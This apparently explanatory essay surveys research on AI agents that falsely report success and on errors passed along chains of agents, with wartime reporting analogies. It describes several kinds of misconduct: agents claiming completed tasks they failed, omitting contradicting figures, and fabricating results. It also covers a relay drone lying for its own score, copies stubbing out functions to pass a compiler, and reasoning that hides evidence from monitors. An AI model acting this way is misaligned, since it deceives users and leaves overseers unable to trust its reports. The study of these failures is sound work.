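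Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything abnormal helped about as much. On single-file tasks, false reports fell from 64 to 25 per cent for DeepSeek, from 83 to 50 per cent for Kimi and from 78 to 30 per cent for GLM.

The study defines deception as a final report that makes the agent's work look more successful than it was, whatever the reason. By that definition, Captain Kuno's telegram about the carriers off Formosa was deception even if he believed every word. Because the faults in the study were artificial, its rates show what agents report after something has gone wrong, but not how often things go wrong in ordinary use.

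### Comparing the claim with the database

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked instead at failures that nobody had planted. One set of records came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" in a database. A program then tests whether the data in the apps has changed as the task required. A false success is a run in which the agent wrote "success" but failed the test, so researchers can identify one without interpreting the agent's language.

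Agents reported "success" in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs in which they recorded a verdict, or 75.8 per cent. This figure covers only two of the four agent designs in the data. Advani left out the other two because they wrote "success" every time they finished, so their verdicts carried no information. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all of which were old by 2026.

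The 75.8 per cent is the share of failures that the agents reported as successes. Advani's counts also imply that about 71 per cent of the two designs' 2,014 "success" reports were false, while all 454 of their "fail" reports were apparently true. The agents' errors therefore all seem to have overstated their success, like those of the crews off Formosa who took cruisers for battleships.

Many of the false successes came from agents that read a list of payments or favourite songs, sometimes repeatedly, and then declared the task complete without having changed anything. When agents failed, they falsely claimed success 88 per cent of the time on the easiest tasks and 70 per cent on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 calls to the apps on average, while those that admitted failure had made 37. This looks more like stopping too early than an elaborate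 attempt to mislead.

Advani's second set of records covers newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. It comes from tau2-bench, where agents handle simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Of 9,876 conversations, 1,730 failed, and in 616 of those failures (36 per cent) the agent reported success. These false successes made up 6 per cent of all conversations. Advani identified them by phrases in the closing message, such as "has been processed", and a human check of 200 cases agreed with this method 91.5 per cent of the time.

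The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but in the cases Advani inspected, it reasoned about why the action should have worked and never considered whether it had.

Only 3 per cent of the telephone company agents' failures were false successes, compared with nearly half at the airline and the shop. In the telephone tasks, the simulated customer could also check and change the state of the system, so they would probably have exposed a false claim in the next message. This suggests that an independent check prevents false reports as well as catching them. But only one setting had such a check, and it had 15 false successes. Telephone problems may also differ from refunds in other ways.

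### Why AI judges missed false successes

Companies that run many agents often have another language model read the record of each task and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on the customer-service conversations. He measured the chance that a judge would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.64. Giving the judges the full specification of the task, which the agent had not seen, did not raise the best score.

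Advani attributes the judges' errors to confident closing messages. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated conversations that ended in a confident claim as 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than those that ended in an admission of failure. Part of this gap is reasonable, since an agent that admits failure has usually failed. But agents that falsely claimed success also benefited from sounding confident, and the honest ones looked worse by comparison. Vivid details from the crews off Formosa had misled Tokyo in much the same way.

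Confident language cannot be the whole explanation, though. When Advani removed the closing message, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved only from 0.58 to 0.64, and DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse. The judges did no better on AppWorld, where they saw only a list of the agent's calls to the apps, with no closing message. There they seem to have taken a long list as a sign of work done. When Advani reminded them that reading data cannot complete a task that requires changing it, GPT-4o improved from 0.39 to 0.54, barely better than chance.

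A much simpler program, which counted words and pairs of words, did better. Advani trained it on examples whose outcome was known, and it scored about 0.83 on customer-service tasks that were not in its training examples. If people could review only a tenth of the conversations, the program would flag 72 per cent of the false successes and the best judge only 13 per cent, though half of the conversations the program flagged would be false alarms.

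Like Fukudome's fixed discount, this program depends on new cases resembling past ones. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on shop conversations, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.67. Like the judges, it reads the record of the conversation and never checks the database. An orchestrator that relies on a subagent's closing message has even less information.

### What developers reported in 2026

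Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which describes how the company tested the model, includes a score for "false completion claims", or claims that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not. A judge model gave the scores after reading about 3,200 simulated sessions. Opus 5 misled users about as often as, or less often than, three other recent Claude models, and it improved most in admitting to bad or lazy work. Anthropic chose many of the scenarios to provoke bad behavior and warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, so they do not measure how often Opus 5 misleads users in ordinary use.

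Anthropic also monitored how its own staff used Opus 5, and found that less than 0.01 per cent of the model's outputs seriously misrepresented how it had reached its answer. *Section 4a*, a summary of the model card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, puts that model's "very rare dishonest behaviors" below 0.0002 per cent. The two figures cover different kinds of behaviour, so they do not show that honesty got worse.

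Early users of Opus 5 were less impressed than its scores would suggest. They complained that it made overconfident claims, sometimes based on data it had invented, and then retracted them theatrically. Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the card with internal discussions. Mythos 5 objected that the draft played down internal measurements suggesting that confident claims followed by retractions had become more common.

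At OpenAI the trend went up and then down. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), also from July, describes tests that replay real work with the new model in place of the old one, so nobody has to plant a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, went beyond what users asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, its misbehaviour included sometimes lying to users, and the highest rate in OpenAI's chart was about 0.25% of OpenAI employees' coding tasks. R&D World quotes the card as acknowledging cases of the model "fabricating research results".

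In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra fabricated completed work much less often, but gives no figure.

This improvement is hard to interpret. OpenAI warns that models may recognise when they are being tested. It also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. A monitor that reads this text could therefore find fewer problems even if there were just as many. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign.

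The rates in the two studies are thousands of times higher than Anthropic's 0.01 per cent, mainly because they are measured differently. Guo and colleagues gave their agents only tasks that would fail, and Advani's main figures are shares of failures. Anthropic's figure is a share of all completions, most of which presumably involved no failure to hide. It also includes only what the monitoring caught. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished leaves no sign of dishonesty in its reasoning, so such monitoring is likely to miss many honest mistakes.

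### Why agents claim success

Guo and colleagues suggest two causes. Developers train models to give answers that look helpful and complete, and the models still do this when they lack the information. Tool errors are also easy to overlook, because they usually appear as a short line of text and nothing forces the agent to stop.

A small example shows how training could create the habit. Suppose a grader gives one point for a task it judges complete and nothing for an admission of failure. The agent has failed, and the grader would accept a false claim of success four times in ten. Claiming success then earns 0.4 points more on average than admitting failure, so training makes the false claim more likely. If the grader also took away one point for every false claim it caught, claiming success would average −0.2 points (0.4 − 0.6). Training would then favour admitting failure, even though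 the grader still missed four false claims in ten.

If the graders used in training are as easy to mislead as Advani's judges, they will often reward false success. Anthropic's review of about 1.5 million training episodes found some in which Opus 5 tried to satisfy what it guessed the grader wanted instead of doing the task. This is consistent with the rewards having caused the behaviour, but does not prove it.

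Agents also make false reports without such an incentive, when they have not checked their work. In one training episode, Opus 5 wrote in its reasoning, "Check sample 1 quickly mentally: trust." It then submitted its program without running it.

### Telling intent from error

The record of an agent's work sometimes shows whether the agent had information that contradicted its false report, which the report alone cannot show. In one of Guo and colleagues' tasks, an agent searched for a dose of the blood thinner Xarelto and logged "Dose found: None", then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

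The reasoning text can be stronger evidence still. Anthropic describes a multiple-choice question on which Opus 5 calculated 3,300 and found that this was not an option. It guessed that 3,600 was the answer in the key and chose it. In its reasoning, it noted that showing the total for current liabilities would reveal the inconsistency and wrote, "So I'll omit the detailed current liabilities total." An honest mistake does not explain this omission. The independent testing group METR found similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, the model extracted hidden solutions during tests and then tried to hide that it had done so.

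Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions. While auditing expenses, Opus 5 noticed that it was about to count a receipt twice and wrote in its reasoning that it would point this out. At that moment, the tool produced the description "the grader likely won't care", although the task had not mentioned a grader. The final report gave the inflated total without a warning. In other cases, the descriptions suggested that the model internally represented its invented facts as invented. These findings come mostly from an early version of Opus 5 and from sessions that monitoring had already flagged, so they show that such cases exist but not how common they are. The tool's descriptions may also be wrong.

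Intent in this sense does not require fear, only that the agent has the contradicting information and leaves it out because of what it would reveal. Training could produce this in roughly the same way as a navy that promoted every captain who reported a sinking and never checked the reports. After some years, many of the navy's senior officers would be men who overclaimed, even if none of them had ever been afraid.

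The effect of asking for honesty is also evidence against fear of the user as the cause. If the agents had hidden their failures because they expected the user to be displeased, an explicit request to report problems would have removed their reason for hiding them. False reports fell by well over half for two of the three models, so these agents could often report a failure but had not done so unprompted. But the three models still gave false reports in 25 to 50 per cent of the tasks, which a trained habit or a failure to check explains better than fear does.

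## False reports between AI agents in a chain

An agent that falsely claims success usually misleads a person who could still check the database. Another agent reading the report may have no other evidence, much like the Naval General Staff in Tokyo, which had to judge a distant battle from telegrams. That agent may also act on the report at once by assigning more work or placing an order. In experiments published in 2026, some false reports came from agents told to lie, some came from agents with something to gain, and others had neither cause.

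### From the user's question to the orchestrator's decision

Anthropic's description of its research system shows where detail can be lost. The orchestrator reads the user's question, makes a plan and saves it outside its context window, because the window cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). It writes each subagent a brief giving the objective, output format, suggested tools and sources, and limits of the task. After the subagents report back, the orchestrator either starts more subagents or passes the findings to another agent, which attaches sources to the claims.

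Some detail is lost when an orchestrator passes instructions to its subagents. Early orchestrators wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others investigated the supply chains of 2025. All three could have reported accurately on the question as they interpreted it and still left a gap that did not show in their reports. Subagents in this system cannot coordinate with one another, and the orchestrator cannot redirect them while they work.

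Information is also lost when subagents report back up the chain. A subagent decides which pages to open and which to believe, and its summary may not show how well it chose. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early agents preferred content farms, websites that mass-produce text to rank high in searches, to academic papers. Users complained that agents were missing obvious information. Until the engineers began recording each step, they could not tell whether the agents had searched badly, picked poor sources or hit a broken tool. The citations added at the end help a reader check what is in the report, but not what a subagent left out. The questioning of airmen after the attacks off Formosa similarly missed whatever the lost crews had seen.

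Condensing also has benefits, because a short summary is easier to work from than a long record. Anthropic says that an orchestrator with subagents beat a single agent by 90.2 per cent on its internal test. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to separate the benefit of condensing from the harm. It defines the "handoff tax" as the extra failure when an agent starts from a summary instead of the full workspace, after allowing for the mistakes that the longer text would have caused.

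Comparing success rates can make a summary look more complete than it is, because a shorter text also removes distraction. Suppose an agent completes 80 per cent of its tasks from the full workspace and 72 per cent from a short summary, but would complete 90 per cent with all the information and none of the distraction. The missing information reduces successes by a fifth, from 90 to 72. The comparison with the full workspace shows a drop of only a tenth, from 80 to 72, because removing the distraction makes up for about half of the loss.

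### Summaries written from other summaries

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text games with hidden rules to find out how much knowledge survives repeated summaries. In one game, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the player has to work out that two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials. The player can earn up to five marks in each game.

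In one arrangement, a single agent played a game eight times and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played once each, and each left its successor a note of at most 300 characters. The limit was tight, but the designers had fitted the complete rules of each game into a note of that length. Given those notes, all six models scored at least 4.6 marks.

Every model did worse in the chain than as a single agent. The table gives average marks over the last four of the eight rounds. The last column gives the share of the single agent's learning that the chain failed to match.

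| Model | One agent with full memory | Chain of eight agents | Share of learning lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.57 | 4.12 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.41 | 3.77 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.07 | 2.40 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.52 | 1.94 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.13 | 1.87 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 games) | 2.22 | 1.79 | 39% |

Liu then looked for the cause in the ten games where each of three models had lost the most marks. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 in the ordinary chain. When the writer of each note could read the full record of all earlier rounds, the score rose to 3.47, although the notes were no longer than before. When each new agent received the full record and no note, the score was 4.29, about the same as the single agent's 4.24, so changing agents did not itself lower the score. The 300-character limit lowered it by about 0.8 marks, and writing each note from the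 previous note lowered it by 1.8, or 70 per cent of the loss. Picking the worst games makes the effect look larger than it usually is, but over all 56 games the full record still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that this model had lost.

According to Liu, an agent cannot pass on what it has not yet understood. The first player may see a lamp change and leave it out of the note because it seems unimportant. The fourth player may see something that would have explained the change, but by then the earlier observation is lost. Telling the agents to record their evidence, or to list what was still uncertain, made little difference. Longer notes helped because they had room for observations that the agents could not yet explain.

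Writers more often left facts out than got them wrong. In the later notes of the two strongest models, over 40 per cent of the facts were missing and only 4 to 6 per cent were wrong. But wrong statements tended to persist, because the next writer repeated them in about half of cases or more and corrected them in a fifth or fewer. For GPT-6.1 Sol, a correct fact was still correct in the next note 89 per cent of the time, close to the nine-tenths assumed in the earlier example where 59 per cent of a report reached the top. The notes still improved over the first few rounds because each player also added something new.

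These losses occurred even though no agent had a reason to hide anything. The games are artificial, but many deployed systems write notes in the same way. When an agent's context window fills up, they replace the older text with a summary and later fold that summary into another one. Wartime staffs aggregated reports in a similar way, each working from the total it had received and not from the crews' own statements. Liu recommends keeping the full record for whoever writes the next summary. Off Formosa, this would have preserved phrases such as "type unknown", but it would not have corrected the crews' mistakes.

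### Accurate copies of a wrong message

Agents can preserve a message almost perfectly if their only task is to copy it. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) gave agents a message with twelve facts, such as who owned a task and when it was due, and told each agent to pass on all of it. After six relays, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a strong model, kept at least 97.3 per cent of the facts in every message format tested. A very small model kept only 61 to 82 per cent.

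How much the small model lost depended on the format. When it wrote ordinary sentences under an instruction to keep every name and number, it kept 96 per cent of the facts after the first relay and 82 per cent after the sixth. In JSON, a structured data format, it kept 80 per cent after the first relay and about 75 per cent after the sixth. About 99 per cent of its JSON messages were still correctly formatted, so a program that checked only the format would have missed nearly all the lost facts.

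Zeng also replaced one correct name with a wrong one after the third relay, again using the small model. The wrong name was still there after the sixth relay in 83 to 100 per cent of chains, depending on the format. Correct names survived about as often. The agents could not have spotted the error, because nothing else in the message pointed to the right name. The Combined Fleet likewise copied Kuno's list of sunken carriers unchanged.

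The error in this experiment was planted, and the relays had no instruction or incentive to mislead. Few deployed agents have to copy a whole message, though. They usually select from it or transform it, which can introduce many more errors. Zeng cites a 2026 study by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi in which accuracy fell from 90.7 to 22.5 per cent over five stages of delegated work.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a chain of three AI agents in which each had to change the text. An "engineer" interpreted a technical report on a product, a "designer" turned this into an advertisement and a "product manager" polished it. Only the engineer saw the original report. The researchers ran the chain three times for each of five products, and a judge model scored how far the final text had drifted from the report, from 1 for full accuracy to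 10 for invention. A score of 4 to 6 meant that the advertisement left out important limits, for example by selling something waterproof only in a pool as ready for the beach. The average scores for the five products ranged from 5.7 to 7.3.

Of the 61 errors the researchers classified in the advertisements, 32 were omissions, 24 were exaggerations, and five were misrepresentations or inventions. Nobody had told the agents to mislead, but a request for advertising copy invites some exaggeration, so the scores probably overstate the drift to expect in something like an accident report. The judge compared only the original with the final text, so the scores do not show which agent introduced the errors. A marketing department could plausibly use a chain like this, preferably with a person checking the result. Japanese staffs similarly turned a damaged ship of unknown type into a sunken carrier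 in their reports.

### A relay with its own score

Huang and colleagues also gave an agent a reason to misreport. Two simulated drones explored a map on which each square was worth between −1 (a hazard) and 2 points. Each round, a coordinator chose several squares and sent their true values to the first drone, which had to relay them to the second. The second drone, which could not see the map or contact the coordinator, picked a square, and the first drone then chose from the rest. Both drones were to maximise the team's score first and their own score second.

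The researchers ran four rounds eight times, which produced 128 reported values. Seventy-two of them (56 per cent) were false. The share of false values in each run ranged from 37.5 to 75 per cent.

In one run that the paper sets out in full, the first drone seems to have misreported values to keep the best square for itself. Each round offered squares worth −1, 0, 1 and 2. The first drone reported the 1 as a 2 and gave the real 2 a lower value. The second drone always chose the square with the highest reported value, which left the best one for the first drone. The second drone had the same two goals, so it could have guessed why its partner might misreport, but its choices show no sign of suspicion.

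The team could still earn the maximum of three points in each of these rounds. The lies therefore fit the first drone's instructions exactly, because they improved its own score without reducing the team's. Swapping two of the four values is enough to make half of all reports false, so a rate of 56 per cent does not mean the relay lied whenever it could. Some lies were more dangerous. In the last round of this run, the first drone reported a hazard as worth one point, and the team would have lost points if the second drone had gone there.

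Huang and colleagues attribute the false values to the incentive, since nobody had instructed the drone to deceive. The pattern of swaps supports this. But they report no comparison runs in which the relay had no score of its own, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 72 false values the incentive caused. The reporting structure is realistic, because an orchestrator often has only the information a subagent chooses to send. An explicit personal score is less realistic, although training might reward a subagent for how its own work looks. Göring's own reputation was similarly at stake when he kept the container error from Hitler.

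### One false witness among five

The next experiment involved lying on instruction. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) used 120 short stories in which characters move an object from one place to another. Five copies of a model each played a character and knew only what that character had seen or heard. Together they had enough information to work out where the object ended up. They exchanged testimony, held three rounds of discussion and voted.

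Each story ran once with five honest agents and once with a deceiver, an agent that had seen the last move and was told to keep the others from finding the truth. Across three models, there were 360 runs of each kind. In both versions, the researchers excluded the deceiver's character from the count and required at least three of the other four to agree. A majority chose the right place in 72.5 per cent of the honest runs, but in only 14.2 per cent of the runs with a deceiver. The failures with a deceiver were split about evenly between majorities for the wrong place and no majority.

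The others had a truthful witness to the last move. By the final round, the three agents who had not seen that move accepted the deceiver's account in 70.7 per cent of their statements and the honest witness's account in 25.4 per cent. Yan and colleagues conclude that agents adopt false testimony more readily than true testimony. But the way the lies worked may explain part of the difference. In one story, Hannah and Lucas both see a turnip arrive in a green pantry, and a deceiver playing Hannah adds that it later went back to a green bottle. Lucas's statement that he saw it reach the pantry does not contradict this, so an agent that trusted both witnesses would look in the bottle. In the stories tested with GPT-5.5, such invented moves did more damage than lies about when the deceiver had seen or heard something.

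The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to test whether the deceiver had to keep arguing. When the key witness left without testifying, the remaining four agents found the right place in 93 of the 120 stories. When it gave false testimony and then left, they found it in only 37. In the last round, the honest agents still referred to the false testimony in 273 statements and accepted its conclusion in 197 of them. When the deceiver stayed, the others cited its story more often as the discussion went on, but the final result was only a little worse.

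Few deployed systems contain an agent with orders to lie, and few settle facts by a vote among five characters in a story, though an attacker who took control of one agent could create a similar situation. The test in which the deceiver leaves is also relevant to honest mistakes, because a subagent that believes its own false report sends the others much the same message and then stops. The models ran with little or no extended reasoning, and might have been harder to fool with more. The Army General Staff passed on a report in a similar way during the war when it copied Kuno's figures into its war diary, though Kuno may have believed them.

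### Agents that did not check

The receiving agents could have caught some of these errors by asking a question or checking the source. Zeng cites an analysis by Cemri and colleagues (2025) that attributes over a third of failures in multi-agent systems to agents working at cross-purposes rather than to weaknesses in the model itself.

Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o ambiguous travel requests and trading orders. When it worked alone, it always asked the user to clarify. When it was the first agent in a chain, it never asked in any of the four scenarios, which the researchers ran three times each. Instead it guessed, for example by picking one of the many towns called Springfield, and passed the task on. The agents that made the bookings received a definite destination and no sign that it was a guess. In the two scenarios where the later agents had enough information to notice the problem,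 they never asked either.

This carelessness was spontaneous, and the set-up is closer to real booking software than the drone or turnip set-ups are. But GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and there were only twelve runs. Each agent also had only one turn, and the later agents had to use theirs to produce a formatted booking or order, which may have discouraged questions. The equivalent step in the wartime cases is the decision, when Tokyo also assumed that someone had already checked.

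Adding reviewers who have no evidence of their own is of limited help. Yan and colleagues had three observers read the discussions that included a deceiver. A majority of observers chose the right place in 32 runs, compared with 31 for the participants, and the deceiver's place in 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants. When observers joined the discussion instead, majorities for the wrong place fell by 90 per cent, but majorities for the right place also fell.

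The observers had become more doubtful without learning where the object was. Vice Admiral Kurita's doubts about the victory off Formosa were of similarly limited use, because only search aircraft could find out how many carriers were left. An orchestrator that doubts a subagent's summary also needs a way to check it, such as the saved files Anthropic recommends or direct access to the database.

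## Would copies with the same goals report honestly to one another?

The people on the wartime staffs that passed on false reports had careers to protect, belonged to rival services and knew different things about the same battle. Copies of one AI model might have no careers or rivalries, and they could share everything they knew. If so, an organisation staffed entirely by such copies might avoid most false reports.

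### The argument from copying

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a future in which AI can do almost any human job and Google is run by AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The real Pichai depends on filtered reports, dashboards and summaries because he cannot oversee 200,000 employees himself. In Patel's version, copies of an AI Pichai replace all 30,000 middle managers, and a central copy with far more computing power makes the big decisions.

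Such a firm, he argues, would have no principal-agent problem. Economists use this term for the difficulty a person (the principal) has in getting someone else (the agent) to act on their behalf when the agent knows more about the work and wants something different. A copy of the chief executive would not seek promotion or defend its own department. It would also share his judgement about what matters, so the chief executive would not have to worry about its loyalty or its competence.

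Patel also suggests how copies could avoid losing information between levels. A central copy could learn from every conversation and decision the other copies had seen. They could send it summaries, exchange their internal states directly, or have engineers write what they had learned into its weights. He expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

Copying would also allow checks that no wartime headquarters had. An orchestrator could avoid the yes-man problem in Prendergast's model by restarting a worker from a copy saved before it heard the orchestrator's opinion, and asking again. It could also give the same job to a second copy and compare the results, or read the log of everything a worker did instead of questioning the worker afterwards. If the aircraft off Formosa had transmitted such logs, the staff would have known what the lost crews saw.

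Patel says he is only 25 per cent sure that firms will work roughly like this. But parts of the argument already apply, because subagents in today's systems are often copies of one model and engineers can save their logs.

### Same weights, different aims

Copies share their weights, but each gets its own task, and those tasks can conflict. In Yan and colleagues' turnip experiment, the deceiver and the agents it deceived were copies of the same model, and a single instruction had turned the deceiver against the others.

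A milder conflict arises in ordinary programming. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using copies of Anthropic's Claude to rewrite Bun, his program for running JavaScript. He writes that the copy that wrote the code wanted it accepted, as a human programmer would, while the copy reviewing it wanted to find faults. He therefore never let a copy review its own work.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that economists' tools for managing employees also suit AI agents. A supervisor's context window may be too small for everything its subagents have read and reasoned. If a subagent also has a different goal from the supervisor's, it can gain by withholding information. It might do something other than its task while nobody is watching, which economists call moral hazard. Or it might pretend to be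 more trustworthy than it is so that the supervisor gives it more freedom, which they call adverse selection.

The paper illustrates moral hazard with a goldmine whose owner cannot see how hard a miner works. Each find is worth either $500 or $2,000, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds, which raises the average from $1,000 to $1,500. A miner on a fixed wage has no reason to make the effort, but a large enough bonus for the larger find gives him one. The bonus works because the owner can see the gold. The nearest equivalent to the bonus for an AI agent is its score in training, but the grader often cannot tell whether the work succeeded.

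Rauba and colleagues present no experiments of their own. Much of their evidence that AI agents develop conflicting goals comes from simulations in which a model learned, for example, that it was about to be replaced. A subagent looking up sources faces no such threat. Copies of one model have also had the same training, so serious conflict between them is probably less likely than between two employees. But the same training also gives them the same bad habits. If it has taught a model to claim success too readily, every copy will do so, including the ones that supervise.

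### A team with limited attention

Private information can cause trouble even when agents report truthfully and their goals fully agree, although Rauba and colleagues accept that it causes none. In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied groups whose members all want the same outcome but know different things. Nobody in such a team has a reason to lie, but it is still hard to decide what each member should find out and pass on when communication takes time or effort.

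Suppose 100 subagents each finish a job and each has one doubt about it, with a 4 per cent chance of being right. Reading and checking a doubt takes the orchestrator one unit of effort, and catching a real fault saves 20. A doubt is then worth reporting only if it has more than a 5 per cent chance of being right (1 ÷ 20). If all 100 subagents report, the checks take 100 units and save 80 on average, so the team does better if they all keep quiet. But the chance that at least one of the doubts is right is 98 per cent (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰). The orchestrator therefore receives 100 clean reports from honest subagents following the best available rule, even though the work almost certainly contains a fault.

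An orchestrator that knew the rule would not take the silence as proof that all was well, but it still could not tell which job was faulty.

Several weak doubts can also add up to a strong one. Suppose two subagents each see a different warning sign. Each sign means a 4 per cent chance of a fault, but in the rare cases when both appear, the chance is 50 per cent. Neither subagent knows what the other has seen, so both stay below the threshold for reporting and say nothing. Subagents that could talk to each other would catch this, but those in Anthropic's research system could not talk to each other.

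Sumner's copies ran into a simpler problem of this kind. About two minutes after he set them to work on all 1,448 files, one copy ran a command that sets unfinished changes aside, another ran the command that restores them, and then a copy ran one that discards them. Each command is normal for a programmer working alone, but the copies were sharing a folder. They were disrupting one another's work without any rivalry, and Sumner banned the commands.

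Full logs ease these problems only if somebody has time to read them. Rauba and colleagues point out that if monitoring required no resources, there would be little reason to delegate. Patel suggests in a footnote that firms may want their AI workers to keep communicating in a compressed form, because compressing a message turns information into insight. The central copy would then still depend on what the other copies chose to leave out.

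### The same mistakes

When one witness confirms another, the confirmation is weaker evidence if both are likely to make the same mistake. Suppose a model is wrong on a fifth of all questions. If three copies made their mistakes independently, all three would be wrong on only 0.8 per cent of questions (0.2³). If they were always wrong on the same questions, that figure would be 20 per cent, and the second and third copies would add nothing.

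*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) comes closest to measuring this. In a graduate course, 53 students put questions to models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 50 times each. The table shows the results for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-choice questions.

| Model | Average share of runs giving the commonest answer | Commonest answer right | Commonest answer wrong when at least 80% of runs agreed |
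|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 79% | 58% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 48% |

Copies of GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, agreed with one another the most but were no more accurate than copies of the mini version. An orchestrator that accepted any answer on which at least 40 of 50 copies of GPT-4.1 agreed would have been wrong nearly half the time. On 28 per cent of the questions, every student who tried them got confidently wrong results from the model. For all the models, answers with more agreement were more likely to be correct, but the correlation was weak.

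These models were old by 2026, and the best result in the table came from making one of them reason before answering, which newer models do routinely. However, a small check on three Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.7, found the same overconfidence in the strongest of the three. Ding also found that part of the agreement came from the position of the options, which is the kind of error a second copy would repeat.

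Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the third expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. The overlap was larger for models from the same company, and for more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

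Some pairs of models make the same mistakes much less often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares repeated answers from pairs of models on GPQA Diamond. In four example pairs, both models gave the same wrong answer in 2.1 to 46.5 per cent of the cases where at least one was wrong. A second model can therefore be a useful check on the first, but someone has to measure how often the two make the same mistakes.

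This weakens the case for asking a fresh copy that has not heard its superior's opinion. The copy cannot be flattering the superior, but if both are copies of the same model, they may start with the same opinion.

### Copies that judge each other's work

A reviewer can also overrate work that resembles its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, even Qwen, which almost never put its own answer first. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8 per cent of the bias.

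A judge might favour its own wrong answer because it does not know the right one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter test of whether the judge favours its own wrong answer more than it would favour a wrong answer from an equally capable model. A judge might also favour its own answers because the wording is familiar. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing only the texts that the judge found most predictable. The bias ratio was still 1.48 for programming tasks but only 1.03 for health questions, where 1 means no bias.

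Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, where LLM judges scored selections instead of written answers and so had no writing style to recognise. The judges no longer favoured their own selections when they did not know who had made them. But they scored selections higher when these were labelled as their own and lower when labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true.

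The findings are compatible if the bias comes from both the author label and something in the text itself. Hiding the author's name removes the bias caused by the label, but a copy could still be persuaded by an argument it would have made itself.

### Fifty workflows and a test suite

Copies that share blind spots can still do reliable work if something outside them exposes their mistakes. This is often possible in software, because anyone can run a program and see what it does.

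Sumner had written Bun mostly in Zig, a programming language that requires programmers to manage the freeing of memory themselves. Mistakes in this had caused many of Bun's crashes. He wanted to translate Bun's 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler (the program that turns code into a working application) rejects many such mistakes. He estimated that the translation would have taken three engineers about a year. In May 2026 he did it in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, using about 50 workflows and up to 64 copies of the model at a time.

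In each workflow, one copy wrote the code, at least two reviewed it and another made corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. One reviewer noticed that the code freed memory that another part of the program was still using, which the compiler had not caught. Sumner's method is almost the opposite of Patel's full sharing. A reviewer that had read the writer's reasoning might have found it as convincing as the writer did.

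The compiler was a useful but incomplete check. At one point it listed about 16,000 errors, and Sumner told the copies to get everything to compile. Some of them replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which do nothing but do compile, and so satisfied the instruction as worded. They also wrote long comments explaining why their workarounds were acceptable. No copy had anything to gain over another by doing this. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and within a few hours the copies had stopped.

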